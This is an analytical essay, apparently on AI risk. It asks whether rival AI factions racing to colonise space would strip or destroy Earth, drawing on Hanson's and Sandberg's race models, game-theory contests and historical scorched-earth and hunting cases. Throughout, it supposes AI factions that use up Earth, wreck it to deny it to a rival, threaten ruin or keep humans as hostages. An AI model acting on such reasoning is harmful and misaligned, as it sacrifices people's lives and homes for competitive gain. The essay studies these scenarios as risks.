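His settlers travel as "seeds". A seed lands at a star, or at some other rich spot in nearly empty space, and grows into a colony. Once the colony has grown enough, it launches more seeds, many of which break down or hit dust on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from light years away, so each star goes to whoever lands first.

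The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the front is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

where s is how long the colony grows before launching, R(s) is what it has to spend by then, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If the seeds fly a distance x at speed v, each generation takes s + x/v, plus a little time for braking, so the front advances at an average speed of

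x / (s + x/v)

Hanson's central condition is that settlers at the very front maximize this speed while keeping G at 1 or more.

G ends up at exactly 1. If G were 2, so that each colony founded two others, some settlers could leave slightly earlier with fewer seeds, still avoid dying out, and pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would then form the front. Settlers would keep trading seeds for speed until only one seed from each colony survived to found another, whether the colony launched ten or ten trillion.

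Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light between stars ten light years apart, and one in a thousand survives. A new colony has enough for one seed and doubles its resources every year. After ten years it can launch about a thousand, and the survivor lands twenty years later, so the front moves ten light years every thirty years. Suppose a second group of colonies keeps half of what it builds for its own purposes. Each of its colonies needs an eleventh year to launch a thousand seeds. After a hundred stars the second group is a century behind, and the first group has already taken every star the second was heading for.

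Hanson's settlers therefore end up putting whatever resources they can into further launches. They don't have to start out wanting to expand, because those who use their resources for anything else fall behind and stop affecting what happens at the edge. This is frontier selection, in which the fastest expanders come to dominate the edge of a spreading population. It also favors sturdier seeds. If a tougher design halved the risk per light year, a colony in this example would need to launch about 32 seeds instead of a thousand, so it would be willing to put about 32 times as many resources into each.

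However, a colony that kept a thousandth of its resources would leave only about 13 hours late, and one that kept a billionth would leave about a twentieth of a second late.

### Toads at the edge

Cane toads in Australia went through something similar. Sugar researchers released them in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that damage cane. For the first few decades the toads spread at roughly 10 kilometres a year, but by the early 2000s they were covering more than 50. Biologists found that the first toads to reach a new place had longer legs than those that came later. The fastest toads arrive together at the edge of the range and breed with one another, which tends to make the next generation there even faster.

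So a frontier can select for speed within decades, without anyone planning it. But toads spread in many short steps, inherit varied bodies, and can't plan for when the continent is full. An AI might copy itself exactly, cross a galaxy in one or two flights, and plan very far ahead. Toads are also still plentiful in Queensland, behind their frontier, while Hanson expects the regions behind his to look very different.

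### What the settlers would leave behind

Settlers who fall behind the front find that others have taken the best stars. They stay longer at each star, accept poorer ones, and send out more seeds to have a reasonable chance of finding an unclaimed star. But they are still trying to catch up, so they won't tolerate very slow growth. They also won't launch seeds that have almost no chance of finding one, so some stars are never settled.

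Surprisingly, Hanson predicts large quiet regions full of unused resources, because the settlers take what they can use quickly and leave. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later book chapter by Hanson, compares the effect to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks nearly untouched.

A faction in a hurry would probably leave most of Earth alone, because the planet's deep rock would take so long to dismantle. It would be more likely to use the surface, where the ore, the water and the first factories are. That could make Earth uninhabitable even if more than 99 percent of its mass were left untouched.

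Timing makes this worse. In Hanson's model, settlers at the front don't launch until growth at their current star has begun to slow, because until then they gain more by staying and building. He infers that such settlers wouldn't leave the Solar System in earnest while its economy was still speeding up. They would first use up the easy opportunities for growth at home, including Earth's surface.

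Hanson developed the model partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A wave of settlers might have passed this way long ago and left a lone untouched system like ours. The model also implies that a wall of settlement should exist somewhere, perhaps very far away, and that resources suited to fast growth should be scarcer than physics alone would lead us to expect, but nobody has found either.

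The emptiness could also end easily. Hanson points out that settlers could occasionally divert a tiny share of their resources at stars far behind the front and still stay competitive for a long time. If a few colonists at each star quit the race and stayed, those stars would soon be well developed. If colonists stayed at only a few stars, they could send out seeds and fill in the rest a little later. He thinks such diversions are likely. Since the race selects against them only weakly, the preferences of those who stay could be fairly arbitrary.

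A wish to preserve the planet where the race began is the sort of arbitrary preference that could survive. To help Earth, it would have to belong to whoever stayed behind, because a kindly faction a thousand light years away couldn't protect the planet if an indifferent one had kept the Sun.

Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He doesn't estimate what share of the available resources the settlers would use up. The phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests they would use most of them, but the model is compatible with a share below a millionth, for example if settlers used only the starlight emitted while the race was passing through.

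### When an agreement could still hold

The race happens only if nobody can stop it. A government strong enough to make every settler want slow expansion for a million years would prevent it. Hanson argues that the decisive period begins when settling other stars first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, those at home can punish anyone who breaks the rules, because later ships will be faster and better equipped than earlier ones. As growth slows, that advantage disappears. Once enough settlers with different aims are moving away at high speed, threats and rewards from home can no longer reach them.

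Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes getting around this by putting superintelligent surveillance on board each probe. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack. Without such an authority, Forethought fears a "galactic anarchy" in which each settlement makes its own rules and nobody can hold the others to anything. The factions would need to agree on the nightwatchman before the first launch and trust that nobody had built a probe without one.

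An agreement about Earth would be easier to enforce in one respect, because Earth stays near the Sun. Light travels from the Sun to Earth in about eight minutes, so factions around the Sun could watch and threaten one another there long after they had lost control of their most distant probes. But the race could give them a reason to break the agreement. If each faction believed that any extra energy from the Sun would win it more stars, it would be tempted to take Earth's light even if the others could easily see it happen.

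### Settlers who can wait

Critics of Hanson's conclusion imagine two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. One wants only to spread. The other wants to fill the stars with people living good lives, but first copies its rival's strategy until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can. At the frontier the two would behave the same way, so selection would favour neither.

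The patient civilisation's probes have to carry its long-term instructions, which add some mass, but any probe able to cross space and build an industry would need an enormous amount of stored information anyway. If the extra instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, or less than four days' travel. Random differences in the distance between stars or in damage from dust would probably matter more.

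The reachable universe is finite, so that small handicap has only limited time to accumulate. In an endless universe it would eventually be fatal, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one. As the last free galaxies fill up, civilisations also have less and less reason to burn resources on speed, until even the keenest expander would gain nothing by it.

Biological settlers might forget their purpose along the way. Computers are much better at remembering, since they can compare several copies of their instructions and repair any errors. This corrects accidental mutations, but an AI could still change its mind on reflection. The factions could also want different things from the beginning, and selection could act on those differences without any mutation. The strategy also demands a great deal of foresight and self-control, though supporters reply that building self-control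 into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

This is a persuasive reply to Hanson on the fate of distant galaxies, but much less so on the fate of Earth. A civilisation can race first and pursue its own aims later because one galaxy is about as good as another, and the stars it passed are still there when it comes back. It could not come back to save people who had died in the first few years of the race. A patient faction that wanted to save them would have to make an exception for Earth at the beginning, when it was under the most pressure, and accept the effect on its chances in the race.

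### Fast probes or many

How much a faction would lose by making this exception depends on what extra resources can buy in the race. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out the physics for settlers who can turn matter into energy perfectly, an ability far beyond anything needed for a Dyson swarm. Suppose that a faction has a fixed mass to spend, makes a share f of it into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The probes' speed is then

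v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light.

| Share of the mass made into probes | Speed compared with light |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 27% | 96% |
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.995% |

Small gains in speed soon require giving up most of the probes. If a faction cuts the share of its matter that it makes into probes from 50 percent to 10 percent, and uses the rest to accelerate them, it has a fifth as many probes and each is 15 percent faster. Cutting the share again to 1 percent takes away nine-tenths of the remaining probes and adds only another half a percent to their speed. The probes must also carry fuel to brake when they arrive. Even with an ideal engine, a probe travelling at 87 percent of the speed of light has to start out at 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and at 99.5 percent it needs about 20 times. At these speeds dust grains hit with the energy of bombs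 and the thin gas between the stars heats the front of the probe, so there is some top speed that more energy can't raise.

In an open race between two groups that start together, Sandberg finds that the group with more resources wins everything by sending the same kind of probe to each of the same destinations and using its extra energy to arrive first. The poorer group could give up most of its targets and send faster probes to a few good ones, but if the richer group saw this, it could do the same. Secrecy and surprise therefore matter a lot. Near the speed limit, extra energy stops helping, and the poorer group may as well gamble on risky probes and hope that the richer group's probes break down.

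This rule is much harsher than the proportional split in the industrial race, where a faction 1 percent smaller ended up with a slightly smaller share. Here it could in theory end up with nothing. For a faction that owns half of the Sun's output, Earth's sunlight equals about one part in a billion of its supply. If a rival had that much more energy for each probe, and both launched at about 87 percent of the speed of light, the rival's probes would arrive 1.2 seconds earlier after 200 light years, ten minutes earlier after 100,000 light years (roughly the width of our galaxy), and 70 days earlier after a billion light years.

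A strict rule of first arrival would still give the rival every star, but only if the two fleets were so well matched that, after journeys of centuries or more, nothing else separated them by more than a second or a few minutes. Engines and interstellar dust both vary, so it would be surprising if a faction could predict its arrival that precisely, let alone rely on the prediction.

A late start would matter more. Suppose that a faction lost a month on Earth while it protected people and launched its probes a month after its rival's, which were flying at 90 percent of the speed of light. The extra energy per probe that it would need to catch up depends on how far they were going:

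| Distance to the target | Extra launch energy needed to make up a month |
|---|---|
| 4.25 light years (the nearest star) | 16% |
| 200 light years | 0.3% |
| 1,000 light years | 0.06% |
| 100,000 light years | 0.0006% |

The late faction could find this energy by launching slightly fewer probes. It would probably have to concede the nearest few stars, but it could compete for the rest of the galaxy almost as well as before. Over very long distances, a delay can even be good strategy. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by a billionth of the speed of light. A rival that noticed could respond by making its own probes faster, so delaying would still have a disadvantage. But a head start of a month is a weak advantage in a race that lasts thousands of years.

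### Harvesting before the long flight

The richer group can also lose if it chooses a poor strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups start from the same solar system and want to reach a destination 200 light years away. One has 80 percent of the resources, launches immediately at 83 percent of the speed of light, and takes 240 years. The other can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light and would need 361 years.

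But the poorer group can win if it first settles nearby stars, gathers their resources and puts them all into one fast launch. It can then arrive after 214 years, 26 years before the richer group. To win, it must spend at least seven years gathering resources, but no more than about 40, or the other group's head start becomes too large. Sandberg adds that the richer group has made a serious mistake, since it could have claimed the same nearby stars first.

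The example treats the captured resources as usable almost at once. In their earlier work on settling the universe, Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that putting such resources to use would take about 40 years, and a delay that long would more than cancel the 26-year gain. Harvesting first works better over longer distances, where even a modest increase in speed saves much more time.

This is bad news for a home system, because anyone would harvest the nearest resources first, and for a faction that started here, those are the Sun and its planets. Still, launching the probes would take few resources compared with those the race could win. Sandberg considers probes so fast that even the faint afterglow of the Big Bang would begin to damage them, each carrying 100 million times its own mass in energy. One solar system is enough to launch probes at 87 percent of the speed of light. To launch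 the faster ones, a civilisation would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide, containing at most 100 million solar systems' worth of matter, or one part in ten trillion of the stars within reach.

He concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste a significant share of all resources, except perhaps when rivals who cannot travel any faster launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success. He also worries about groups that lose contact before they have agreed on any rules, since conflict might push them to use up energy early that would be worth vastly more later, when the universe is colder. He assumes that settlers keep what they claim, partly because they could destroy it before an invader got any use from it.

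But a race that used only a negligible share of the reachable universe could still use up all of our solar system, where it would begin, so the smallness of that share is not much comfort to anyone who lives here.

### How much of home each side would spend

A simple contest helps to show when that would happen. Two factions each own half of a galaxy, and there is a second, empty galaxy of equal value. Each faction decides how much of its own half to burn on probes, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they spend. If faction A spends a and faction B spends b, A finishes with

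(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

The first part is what A has left at home and the second is what it wins. A should keep spending until spending one more unit would win it only one more unit, which happens when b / (a + b)² = 1. The factions are identical, so they spend the same amount, a = b = 0.25. Each spends half of what it had, wins half of the new galaxy and finishes with 0.75. If they had both agreed to spend almost nothing, they would have divided the new galaxy in the same way and finished with almost 1 each.

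If the prize is worth V instead of 1, the same calculation gives spending of V/4 for each side, until they run out.

| Value of the prize (V) | Each side spends | Each side keeps at home | Each side finishes with | If neither had to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 |

When the prize is worth 1, each faction chooses to leave half of its home resources out of the race. Earth could be in that half. A faction that spared Earth would launch as many probes and win as many stars as one that didn't. It would give up only its other uses for Earth, so its decision would depend on whether it cared about people at all, as it would for an AI without rivals.

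Once the prize is worth 2 or more, two competing factions spend everything they have on the race, so there is no unspent half that could include Earth. Anything a faction leaves for people is something it isn't spending on probes, and with a prize of 10, each unit it holds back means about five fewer units of new territory. Having more rivals also increases spending. With a prize of 1, two factions spend half of their combined resources, while ten factions with equal shares spend 90 percent. Those ten spend everything once the prize reaches about 1.1.

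The factions have the most to gain, relative to what they own, at the start of the race, when they hold one solar system and there are at least 10²¹ other stars to win. Later, when they hold many galaxies and are competing for the few that remain, they have much less reason to use up what they have. On this model, because the race starts in our solar system, the factions would strip it more thoroughly than anywhere else.

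Even if two factions were spending everything they had, one that left Earth its sunlight would win only about one part in 2.2 billion fewer stars. That is more than 200 billion stars, but an AI willing to give up a billionth of its winnings for people would still accept the loss. If the factions were turning matter into launch energy, as Sandberg assumes, sparing Earth would mean giving up its mass as fuel. The loss would then be about three parts in a million, thousands of times more than that AI would accept.

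### When extra spending stops helping

The contest model assumes that using more resources always wins more stars, which may well be false. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and makes a probe less than 1 percent faster. If a tiny share of the Solar System's resources can send probes to every reachable star at nearly the highest possible speed, using the rest gains nothing. Suppose that using more than a millionth of those resources made no difference. Both factions would then stop at their millionth, however valuable the stars were, and Earth could be among what they left unused.

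Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could send large numbers of self-copying probes between galaxies with resources that are small on an astronomical scale. Long flights would weaken selection at the frontier. Sandberg notes that the settlers in Hanson's model make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas probes that fly straight to distant galaxies go through only a few.

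People who expect more waste reply that factions could also use resources for things other than speed. A faction could send more colony ships to each star, or armed escorts to take it from whoever arrived at the same moment. Settlers partway across the universe might also find tempting new targets at the edge of their own range, and start the contest again with far more resources to use up. These replies are harder to assess than the arguments about speed because they depend on how newly landed probes would fight each other, which nobody has a good model of.

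A faction would have little reason to use up the last of the Solar System's resources just to make its probes faster, and a planet's worth of sunlight would be the easiest part to spare. But if the number of probes and their weapons decide who gets each star, factions might keep using up resources long after faster probes had stopped being useful. Earth would then be safe only if its owner were willing to win somewhat fewer stars to protect it.

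## War between AI factions: destroying Earth to deny it to a rival

A faction that wanted to spare Earth could still lose it to an attack. If defeat looked likely, it might wreck the planet's factories and power stations so that the attacker couldn't use them, a tactic known as resource denial or scorched earth. Factions racing for industry or for the stars would harm people because they were in a hurry, whereas a faction at war might ruin the place where people live without gaining any resources.

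### When wrecking a place makes sense

Suppose faction A holds a place that faction B is trying to capture, and A expects to lose it with probability p. The place is worth V to A and would be worth R to B. A number w measures how much A minds B's gains. If w is 1, A minds B gaining a factory as much as losing one of its own, and if w is 0, A doesn't care what B has. By leaving the place alone, A can expect

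(1 − p) × V − p × w × R

If A destroys the place, neither side gets anything from it. A therefore does better by destroying it when

p × w × R > (1 − p) × V

If a place is worth the same to both sides, the condition simplifies to p > 1/(1 + w). If w is 1, A should destroy the place as soon as it is more likely to lose it than to keep it. If w is 0.1, A has to be more than 91 percent sure of losing it. With only two factions, w is probably high, because B could use whatever it captured to attack A again. With ten factions it would be lower, since A would bear the whole loss while the other eight shared the benefit of a weaker B.

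Suppose the place is Earth, and A runs all the industry there, sees an 80 percent chance of losing it, and minds B's gains half as much as its own losses. The condition holds because 0.8 × 0.5 is more than 0.2. It holds however much industry Earth has, since V and R shrink together, but how much A gains by destroying Earth depends heavily on that amount.

| Earth's share of all industry | What A gains by destroying it, as a share of all industry |
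|---|---|
| 90% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 part in a million | 1 part in 5 million |
| 1 part in 200 million | 1 part in a billion |

Suppose A also owns half of the industry in space. If Earth holds 90 percent of the total, A's share in space is only 5 percent, so A would destroy Earth even if it were certain to lose that share in return. If Earth holds a millionth of the total, A's share in space is nearly half, and a one-in-2.5-million chance of losing it would be enough to deter A.

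Slight concern for people would begin to protect Earth much later than fear of retaliation would. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of all industry would still destroy Earth if the planet held a millionth of that industry. Its concern would save Earth only once the planet's share had fallen below one part in 200 million.

The incentive to destroy Earth is therefore strongest early, and it could fade within a few years. Once industry in space matches Earth's, about 20 more doublings would reduce Earth's share to a millionth. That would take a little over three years at one doubling every two months, or nearly twelve years at one every seven months.

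The danger could last longer than these numbers imply, for two reasons. First, if factories in space still needed chips from Earth, a few chip plants here would be worth far more to a rival than their share of industry suggests. Second, one faction might move everything into space while its rival still depended on Earth. That faction would lose nothing by wrecking the planet, so its V would be zero and any chance of hurting the rival would satisfy the condition.

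While both sides still live on Earth, neither could ruin the whole planet without crippling itself, so each would probably wreck only the regions it was retreating from. They would target machines, because poisoned air would kill people but leave the factories running, which would deny a rival AI very little unless it still relied on human workers.

### Deterring an invader

In his model of the race for the stars, Sandberg assumes that settlers keep what they claim, because they could burn it all before an invader got hold of it. The invader would then have paid for an invasion and won nothing. If an attack costs C and the defender will destroy a share q of what the attacker wants, attacking pays only when

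(1 − q) × R > C

If q is close to 1, hardly any attack is worthwhile. The threat is also believable, at least at the last moment, when p is almost 1 and the defender has almost nothing left to lose by carrying it out. But a defender who waits that long may be too late, and one who acts sooner may destroy something it could have kept.

A scorched-earth threat would protect Earth less well than it would protect a distant star in Sandberg's model. A faction with bombs can destroy factories, but the ore and sunlight will remain, and an attacker that can wait will still want them. Sandberg also makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. In a close race, that exception might cover most invaders, because an attacker that mainly wanted to stop its rival's growth would benefit if the rival destroyed its own factories.

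As long as the threat to destroy Earth worked, people there would avoid an invasion. But the AI controlling Earth would be ready to destroy it, and a false alarm could kill them. The threat would also keep out even a rival that would have treated them better.

### Who gives way to a threat

A faction could also threaten to destroy Earth in order to take something from its rival, but the rival would have more reason to doubt this threat than one meant to deter an invasion. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, compares two drivers. One parks across the road, so the other must decide whether to crash. A driver who finds the road blocked and threatens to crash unless the car moves has no such advantage. A faction that rigs Earth to burn if anyone invades is like the parked driver, because the invader must decide whether to set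 off the disaster. A faction that threatens to burn Earth unless its rival hands over half of the Solar System would have to start the disaster itself.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, thinks reckless parties would gain from such threats anyway. He was arguing against an idea in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Roughly, the idea is that a group can copy any strategy its rivals use to gain influence, so a group that starts with half the resources should end up with about half.

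Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* gives a counterexample. Two players, A and B, each want to win, but both can lose. Each scores 3 for winning. A also scores 2 if B wins, because A would much rather B win than everything be ruined, while B scores nothing unless it wins. A moves first and has a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both lose. A can press it, pass it to B, or surrender. If A passes, B has the same choices, but pressing the button now gives B the 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

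If B gets the button, it will press it, since a 60 percent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and a 50 percent chance is worth 1.5. A can foresee this, so it can expect only 1.2 if it passes. It can expect 1.8 if it presses, and it gets 2 if it surrenders. So A surrenders, nobody presses the button, and B wins outright.

If A had valued B's victory as little as B values A's, A would have pressed on, with a 40 percent chance of ruin for both. A's caution avoids that risk but also makes A lose the contest. A can't copy B's strategy, because it depends on B not caring what happens if B loses.

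One participant in the discussion thought that negotiation between AIs would be fairly easy, since few would probably want only to spread. Dai replied that negotiation is easy in his game too. The players reach an efficient result without taking risks, but the cautious one still does badly. The numbers in the game are invented, and with different numbers A would fight or B would pass. Still, I see no obvious reason why real contests between AIs would avoid this problem.

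Surrender would be safer than battle for people on Earth. But the faction that surrendered might well have been cautious because it cared about those people, and its surrender would leave them under the control of the faction that had been willing to risk the planet.

The cautious faction, A, could protect itself by sometimes refusing to give in to threats. Suppose A and an equally powerful faction, B, would normally split everything evenly, but B threatens to ruin it all unless it gets 60 percent. If A refuses more than one time in six, B can expect less than the 50 percent it would have had without the threat. This deters B only if B believes A will refuse that often and works out its expected share. If B makes the threat anyway and carries it out when refused, A's policy exposes people to a more than one-in-six chance of ruin.

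### Romania's oil, 1916

In late 1916, Germany and its allies were overrunning Romania, which had some of the few oil fields within their reach. The British government sent an engineer, Lieutenant-Colonel John Norton-Griffiths, to destroy the fields first. According to Europe Centenary, a history website, he and his team filled 1,500 wells with debris and burned another 1,000. They also destroyed 70 refineries and about 830,000 tons of oil and oil products.

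The Romanians hesitated, for reasons that fit the condition above. A government commission wanted to burn the stored oil but keep the refineries, because it expected the army to retake the area. Britain had less to lose and promised that the Allies would pay compensation after the war. Norton-Griffiths went ahead at Târgoviște without Romanian orders. At Câmpina, where a refinery stood next to homes, his team lit the fire on 5 December, just as German troops entered the town.

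Germany got no Romanian oil for several months. But the Câmpina refinery was working again by February 1917, and the Germans used 461,491 tons that year, a little over half the amount Norton-Griffiths had destroyed. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, describes a slower recovery at about 200 wells and puts the supply in 1917 at 1,000 tons a day.

It is hard to say how much of the shortage the fires caused. Gliech (2015), in *Petroleum*, gives Romania's output as 1.8 million tons in 1914 and 0.7 million in 1917. Output had already fallen to 0.9 million in 1916, though the fires started only in the last five weeks of that year. The figures for 1918 conflict. Europe Centenary's *The evolution of the Romanian economy under the German military administration* reports that output in occupied Romania rose to 817,921 tonnes, while Gliech gives 100,000 for the whole country. The destruction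 clearly delayed and reduced Germany's supply but didn't end it.

Romanian oil production took another six years after the German withdrawal to return to its pre-war level, according to GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil*, which attributes the slow recovery to weak demand as well as the damage.

### Soviet industry and stores, 1941

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin ordered people to take away whatever they could and destroy the rest. Officials had made no plans for this because, before the war, it had been treasonous to suggest an invader might get far. Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, calls the evacuation of the arms factories inspired improvisation.

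The Soviets stripped or blew up most of the steelworks on the Dnipro river in Ukraine before the Germans arrived. Priemel's *Occupying Ukraine* cites a German estimate that only 2,550 of the district's 26,400 electric motors were left. At Zaporizhzhya, only 20 of 4,000 remained. But German troops took Mariupol by surprise and captured its plants largely intact. The Soviets also failed to clear all the food stores and herds. In the last three months of 1941, the German economic office in one Ukrainian district obtained 5,880 tons of grain and nearly 64,000 cattle.

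The Soviets couldn't move the ore. Germany badly needed manganese for its steel, so its engineers repaired the demolished mines at Nikopol with machinery from elsewhere in Ukraine. By September 1942 the mines were producing more than their pre-war record. Priemel concludes that without Ukraine's raw materials the German war effort would probably have come to a halt well before 1945.

Moving the factories worked better than wrecking the mines, but it disrupted production. Soviet aircraft production fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth, partly because so many factories were on trains. By 1944 it had reached 3,400 a month. Harrison estimates that total Soviet war production exceeded Germany's by as much as two thirds. An AI faction could evacuate more easily, since software can be transmitted at the speed of light and a small set of machines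 can build the rest. A faction that had already copied itself into space would have less to lose on Earth, so it might be more willing to wreck what it left behind.

Soviet forces also blew up the great dam on the Dnipro to slow the German advance, and the flood killed Soviet citizens downstream. A historian interviewed by RFE/RL thought a German report of about 3,000 deaths was probably close, and dismissed claims of 80,000 or more.

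### Kuwait's oil wells, 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, placed explosives on Kuwaiti oil wells, and warned that oil fields would burn if war came. This was close to the threat that Sandberg has in mind, but it did not deter the American-led coalition, which attacked in January 1991, mainly to force Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire that January and February.

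Smoke from the oil fires hid some targets from aircraft, but it did little to slow the coalition, which won the ground war in 100 hours. Some experts expected the fires to last for years, but crews put out the last one in November 1991, and by 1993 Kuwait was pumping about as much oil as it had before the invasion. It had lost around a billion barrels, roughly 1 percent of its reserves. Iraq gained little from the fires, and the United Nations made it hand over part of its oil income until 2022, for a total of $52.4 billion in compensation for the invasion and occupation, including $14.7 billion for the damaged oil fields.

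In all three countries, the enemy or the owner restored production within months or a few years. A temporary loss would matter much more to AI factions, because a delay like the one Norton-Griffiths caused could decide a close race between them. If factions doubled in size every year, one that lost six months of growth to sabotage would be 29 percent smaller than a rival it had previously matched.

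### Harm that nobody intends

A war could also make Earth unlivable even if neither side wanted to deny it to the other. The oil fires in Kuwait darkened the sky and cooled the ground beneath the smoke. Some scientists had feared that they would disrupt the weather across Asia, but the smoke didn't rise high enough, and rain soon washed most of it out. Burning cities or large impacts could put soot and dust much higher, where it might block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. A faction might even block sunlight on purpose to weaken a rival that ran on solar power, and crops would fail as a side effect.

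Fighting around the Sun could have a similar effect. Without constant steering, the parts of a Dyson swarm would collide and break up, so a limited attack might be enough to wreck it. The fragments couldn't turn edge-on to let sunlight through to Earth. Small pieces also block more light per kilogram than large ones, so the wreckage could dim the Sun more than the swarm had, at least until sunlight pushed the finest dust away. Debris in orbit around Earth would make launches riskier, which could keep industry and its waste heat on the planet for longer.

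Factions at war would also need land, water and electricity, and would take them from people. German planners accepted before the invasion that tens of millions of people would starve, and the occupiers of Ukraine took nearly everything they could get hold of. In July 1941 one general saw no sense in running factories merely to employ people whom Germany could not feed. An AI faction could do the same without hating people, for example by using a city's power supply to build weapons, which would stop the water pumps.

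An agreement not to destroy Earth would not prevent any of these harms. Some of them might take little effort to avoid, though, and a faction willing to wreck the planet to deny it to a rival might still leave a city its electricity if the war didn't depend on it.

### Reasons to hold back

Fear of retaliation is probably the strongest restraint once industry has spread into space. Solar collectors are fragile and exposed, so a faction that destroyed a rival's property on Earth could expect to lose many of its own collectors. The threat deters only if the rival can still strike back. A faction that expected to win the war with one surprise attack would have little to fear. Factions would be most likely to expect this early on, when nearly everything was in one place.

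Humans might also be useful alive, at least until robots replaced them, and factions might have to compete for their help. The occupiers of Romania needed food as well as oil, so they kept Romanians fed but did not leave them free. Rauchensteiner describes how they let a quarter of their Romanian prisoners go home to farm, guaranteed fixed prices for the harvest and paid cash for livestock. They also used forced labour and fined or imprisoned people who refused to work.

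Even a faction that no longer needed human workers might keep people as hostages. Hostages are valuable only if the rival cares about them, so a rival that showed it cared would give the faction a reason to keep people alive, but also a reason to threaten them. The faction wouldn't need all of humanity or a habitable planet for this, because a few million people in a shelter might be enough.

Finally, war would destroy resources that the two sides could share instead. Suppose that two equally strong factions are fighting over everything in the Solar System and the war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect to get 40 percent on average, so both would do better under any division that gives each more than that. They might still fail to agree if each overestimated its own strength, or if neither trusted the other to keep its word after a few more doublings had changed the balance between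 them.

But humans would have no say in that negotiation unless they could still do some damage or one of the factions represented them. Two factions could agree to end their war by dividing Earth between them, and each could then build over its half.

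## Whales, fur seals and bison: what open hunting left behind

AI factions have never competed for a planet, but people have often competed for resources that nobody owned. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, hunters raced one another for North American bison, North Pacific fur seals and great whales. Some of these animals were worth much more than others, so the hunts offer some evidence on whether competitors spare what is hardly worth taking.

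### When hunters stop

The owner of a fishing ground would limit the number of boats, because too many would reduce the profit. Under open access, any profit attracts another boat, so more arrive until each one's catch barely covers its costs. Gordon argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) that overfishing happens because the sea's resources yield no rent, which is what a resource earns beyond the cost of using it.

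Suppose a day's fishing costs a crew $100, including what they could have earned ashore, and each fish sells for $1. On an untouched ground a boat catches 1,000 fish a day, and the catch falls in proportion to the stock. Boats will keep coming until each catches only 100 a day, which happens when nine-tenths of the fish are gone. In general, hunting stops paying when the stock falls to

S = w / (p × α)

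where w is the cost of a day's hunting, p is the price of one animal, and α is the share of the stock that a hunter can catch in a day.

The last tenth of the fish survive because they cost more to catch than they are worth. If the price doubled, or a better net doubled the catch, the boats would return and halve the remaining stock. A crew that held back out of concern for the fish would save few of them, since other crews would catch most of what it left.

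### Bison

About 10 to 15 million bison still lived on the Great Plains in the late 1860s. Hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years, and by the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild bison remained there. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011) traces the slaughter to a discovery in Europe.

Before 1870, hunters could sell bison hides with thick winter coats as robes, but other hides were worthless and the meat usually spoiled before it reached a market. Then tanners in England and Germany learned to turn the hides into tough leather for boot soles and the belts that drove factory machines, and hunters could suddenly get almost $3 a hide. Taylor estimates that a good crew of four could bring in $4,500 a month, compared with perhaps $200 between them in other work.

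Bison leather competed with cattle leather in a world market, and even in the peak year of 1875 bison made up only 3 or 4 percent of exported hides. The price therefore barely moved. It didn't fall enough to slow the hunt when hides were plentiful, as it normally would have, or rise enough to alert anyone when the herds were nearly gone.

No one counted the kill, so Taylor reconstructed it from trade records. Subtracting estimated cattle hides from total American hide exports leaves about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, or almost nine million animals killed once waste is included. As a check, Taylor compared Britain and France, where tanners could use the hides, with Canada, where there is no sign that they could. While hunters were destroying the southern herd, the American share of raw hides entering Britain and France rose by nearly five percentage points from almost nothing,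 with no such surge in Canada. Taylor calls the case largely circumstantial, but export demand explains the timing better than the usual account, which blames the railways. The Union Pacific had crossed bison country by 1867, and the slaughter didn't start for another four or five years.

The northern bison herd lasted longer because the Sioux made it dangerous to reach and kept most hide hunters out. After the US Army defeated the Sioux, the hunters destroyed the herd in about three years.

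If a crew's kill had shrunk in proportion to the herd, as the formula assumes, income from hides would have stopped covering the crew's wages when about 4 percent of the bison, or roughly half a million, were left. Fewer survived, probably because bison live in groups, so a crew that found one of the last groups could still kill most of it in a day. Rarity also made some of the animals more valuable. Robes and trophies rose in price, and in 1886 the Smithsonian's William Hornaday spent four months and two expeditions hunting some of the last wild bison for a museum display.

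The government could have limited the bison hunt, as it already limited the killing of fur seals on its Alaskan islands to 100,000 a year. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect female bison, but President Grant did not sign it, and it never became law. His interior secretary had written that he would not seriously regret the loss of the bison, because Native Americans would then have to depend on farming. For officials who thought this way, the slaughter was a way to deny Native Americans a resource.

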